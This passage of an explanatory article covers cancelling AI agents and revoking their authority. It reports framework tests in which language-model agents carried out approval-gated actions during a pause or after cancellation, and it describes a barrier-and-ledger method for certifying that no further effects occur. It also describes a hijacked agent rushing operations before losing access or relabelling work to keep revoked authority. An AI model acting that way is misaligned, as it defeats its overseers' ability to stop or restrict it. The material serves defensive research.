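| Resume after approval | LangGraph and LangGraph.js repeated an effect from before the pause |

CrewAI failed the deadline test differently, reporting the timeout only after the tool had finished and taken effect. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside. OpenAI's Agents SDK wouldn't let developers set its built-in time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. This seems the safest choice because developers learn of the problem before the agent runs.

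Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger the approval failure. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action that needed approval went ahead during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. These figures measure failures of approval, not cancellation. The two models Khan tested on an independent benchmark usually made such calls one at a time. Khan also found 13 public reports of similar failures, two of which involved cancellation. In one, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out.

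Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, which must release every effect before a tool performs it. After a cancellation, SoundGate refuses all further effects from that run, even if a leftover thread finishes ten minutes later. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. But SoundGate can't recall an effect it has already released, and a tool that bypasses it can still act.

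Tools can also help by checking for cancellation while they work. Khan tried this with Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows. A tool that sent Temporal regular heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped before acting, while one that sent none acted anyway.

When the framework checks for a stop also matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), an analysis of the software around a model, compares checking once per step with checking before every tool call and every new request to the model. Checking once per step adds less overhead, but a tool can start just after the check. For an agent that makes payments, the extra checks are clearly worth the overhead. The analysis also recommends testing a stop in every phase, including during a tool call, an open approval request and the wait before a retry. One of its stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

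### Retiring one principal's authority

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that nothing more can happen under one grant, without shutting down everything else. They call this root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original grant, here the manager's, and "quiescence" means that no service in the system will accept another effect under it. Each grant has a version number. If the manager's grant is at version 7 when the manager ends it at noon, the procedure works as follows:

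1. A central ledger records at 12:00:00 that version 7 has ended. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages in transit under that version.
2. From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or enlarge any authority under version 7. Work that it authorized earlier can still reach a service.
3. Each service that can produce an effect places a barrier in its own log and refuses every later attempt that relies on version 7, including attempts from queues and timers. The payment service places its barrier at 12:00:03.
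4. The services account for every message on the list. Each message must end up accepted by a known service, refused at a barrier or expired under a deadline that a service enforces.
5. Work that also has independent authority can move onto it. This takes a new authorization decision, and the work itself must stay exactly the same.

A verifier then combines the services' signed reports. If they account for everything, it issues a certificate.

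Some effects can slip in between the first and third steps. If the payment service accepts a payment at 12:00:01, the ledger has already retired the grant, but the barrier isn't there yet. Zhu and Wang allow this if the service writes a receipt for the payment and its log shows the order

acceptance < barrier < receipt.

The receipt comes last because the service's list of accepted payments may be incomplete until the barrier is in place. All three events are in one service's log, so the result doesn't depend on whether clocks at different services agree.

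Messages between services have to be tracked separately, because both services can correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still in transit. Comparing the number of messages sent and received isn't enough, because the totals still match if one message is lost and another arrives twice. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier and match sent and received messages individually.

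Whether the furniture payment goes out depends on when the payment service last checks authorization. If it checks again at 14:00, the barrier stops the payment. If the 11:55 check was final, the payment counts as accepted before the barrier. The service writes a receipt, the verifier can issue its certificate, and the money still leaves at 14:00. The manager therefore has to read the receipts as well as the verdict. The company should also configure the payment service to check authority when it sends the money, not only when it schedules the payment.

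### Three possible verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every barrier is in place, and the reports account for all work and messages | Rely on the listed services to accept nothing more under the old grant |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows that something can still act, or that a service accepted an effect after its barrier | Stop the remaining work, move it to other authority or investigate the breach |
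| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | Find the evidence or isolate the service |

Evidence of a live payment takes priority over missing evidence. If one service reports a queued payment and another doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent".

A timeout must never change either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". Suppose the company asks the bank about a transfer and gets no reply for ten minutes. The bank may have discarded the transfer, or it may be about to send the money, and the company can't find out which by waiting longer.

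If the bank enforces a deadline by refusing to send any transfer after 12:10, and the company has good reason to trust the bank's clock, the company can rule out the transfer being sent after that time. It could not conclude this just because it had stopped waiting.

### A worker with two principals

Suppose the payment agent works for both the manager and the controller, and has four payments in progress when the manager's authority ends. For each payment, the system records the authority it is being made under and any other that would be sufficient.

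| Payment | Authority in use | Sufficient authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 for furniture | Manager | Manager | The barrier refuses it |
| €4,000 for lighting | Manager | Manager or controller | It can continue if the system moves it to the controller's authority |
| $1,000 deposit for chairs | Controller | Controller | It continues unchanged |
| $200,000 to a new supplier | Manager and controller | Both together | The barrier refuses it |

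In Zhu and Wang's notation, the lighting payment has two sufficient sets, {manager} and {controller}, while the $200,000 payment has only one, {manager, controller}.

Before the lighting payment can continue under the controller's authority, the system has to confirm that the controller's grant is current and authorize the payment again under that grant. It then replaces the old authority in a single step, without changing the amount or the account. Without these steps, the agent could keep using the manager's authority by relabelling its work.

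If the manager ended the grant because of a forgery, someone should also examine the lighting invoice before the system moves the payment.

### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and ran it on 17 cases, which all ended as they expected. In the central comparison, a separate worker program scheduled an effect, and the test system then sent a cancellation. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then presented the effect to a simulated service.

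| Setting | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Old authority retired, but no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Old authority retired and a barrier in place | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, after the system restarted | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a program that had loaded out-of-date records | 1 | Refused |

The worker scheduled its effect before any of these measures took place, so the comparison shows that the barrier caused the refusals. In two other cases, one service couldn't report its state or had no barrier, and the verdict was "indeterminate", as intended.

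Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker that examines the record of each run without using the prototype's code. It confirmed all 17 results. They then altered records in 44 ways, such as moving a message to after retirement, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that each record looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

Zhu and Wang themselves designed the cases, the expected outcomes and the alterations. The effects were harmless entries in a local file, and the tests used no real bank, MCP server or A2A agent. The tests show that the prototype follows its rules in these cases, including after a restart. They don't show how many real services could provide the barriers and records the method needs, or how long a real shutdown would take.

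### Services that can't be certified

Some services offer neither a way to list pending work nor a barrier. Suppose a small bank accepts payment files by email and replies only when it has processed them. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can always give the right answer about such a service. The company would have the same evidence whether or not the bank was holding a payment, so the verdict has to stay "indeterminate" unless another control rules out the payment.

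The company can depend less on such a bank by holding scheduled payments in its own payment service until they are due. A barrier there would stop any payment the company had not yet sent. The bank would hold each payment for minutes instead of weeks, although the company still couldn't certify what happened during those minutes.

Like Liu and colleagues' monitor, a certificate covers only listed services, so the agent could still send money through a second bank that nobody had recorded.

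### Stopping, reversing and compensating

Even a valid certificate doesn't bring back money that has already gone. Stopping an effect prevents it from happening. Reversing it restores the earlier state exactly, which is possible only for effects that meet a test like Waghmare and Sufi's. Compensating for it means taking a new action to offset the harm, such as asking for a refund, and may fail or recover only part of the loss.

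One order can need all three. Suppose the company's agent is halfway through buying office chairs when the manager revokes its authority.

| Step | State at noon | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside €4,000 of the budget | Done | Reverse: release the money |
| Pay a €1,000 deposit | Done | Compensate: ask the seller for a refund |
| Send the seller a delivery address | Done | Compensate: cancel the delivery, though the seller still has the address |
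| Pay the €3,000 balance | In a queue | Stop: refuse it at the barrier |

Database researchers described a way to plan for this in 1987. In a "saga", a long transaction is split into smaller steps, and the developer writes a compensating action for each. Zhu and Wang point out that compensation is a deliberate action that revocation doesn't trigger automatically. It also needs its own authority, because the revoked agent should no longer be able to contact the seller or move money. The company could give a person or a separate agent permission to cancel orders and request refunds, but not to make payments.

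The barrier should be in place before compensation starts, because if the company gets its deposit back while a retry is still waiting, the retry could pay the deposit again. The company should also keep money reserved for any payment whose outcome is uncertain.

### Whether to let a half-finished operation complete

Suppose the currency agent has converted $4,700 into €4,000 for the lighting supplier, but the company hasn't yet paid the supplier. If the manager revokes the agents' authority now, the company holds euros it may not need and still owes the supplier. Converting the money back would mean paying another fee. Letting the payment go ahead is better if the invoice is genuine, and much worse if it is forged.

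The best argument for letting operations finish is that many are unsafe to stop partway. For example, a transfer shouldn't stop after the money has left one account but before it has reached the other. A service can avoid this by treating the debit and credit as one operation and checking authority just before it begins. Similarly, a month-end batch should be able to stop between payments but not during one.

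But a general right to finish would weaken every revocation. A hijacked agent could start hundreds of operations whenever it expected to lose access, then claim that each was already under way. A single "operation" could also cover the whole month-end batch. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, work that has started may finish only if a service accepted the effect before that service's barrier, or if the work moves to independent authority.

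The reason for the revocation should guide the choice. If the manager is moving to another department, the company can block new work and have the manager's successor approve the remaining step of each operation. If an invoice is forged or someone has stolen a key, the company should refuse every step that it can still stop, even if that leaves some work half done. Somebody can then check the lighting invoice and, if it is genuine, authorize one payment of €4,000 to the supplier's account on file. The payment service can make that payment without restoring any of the revoked agent's authority.
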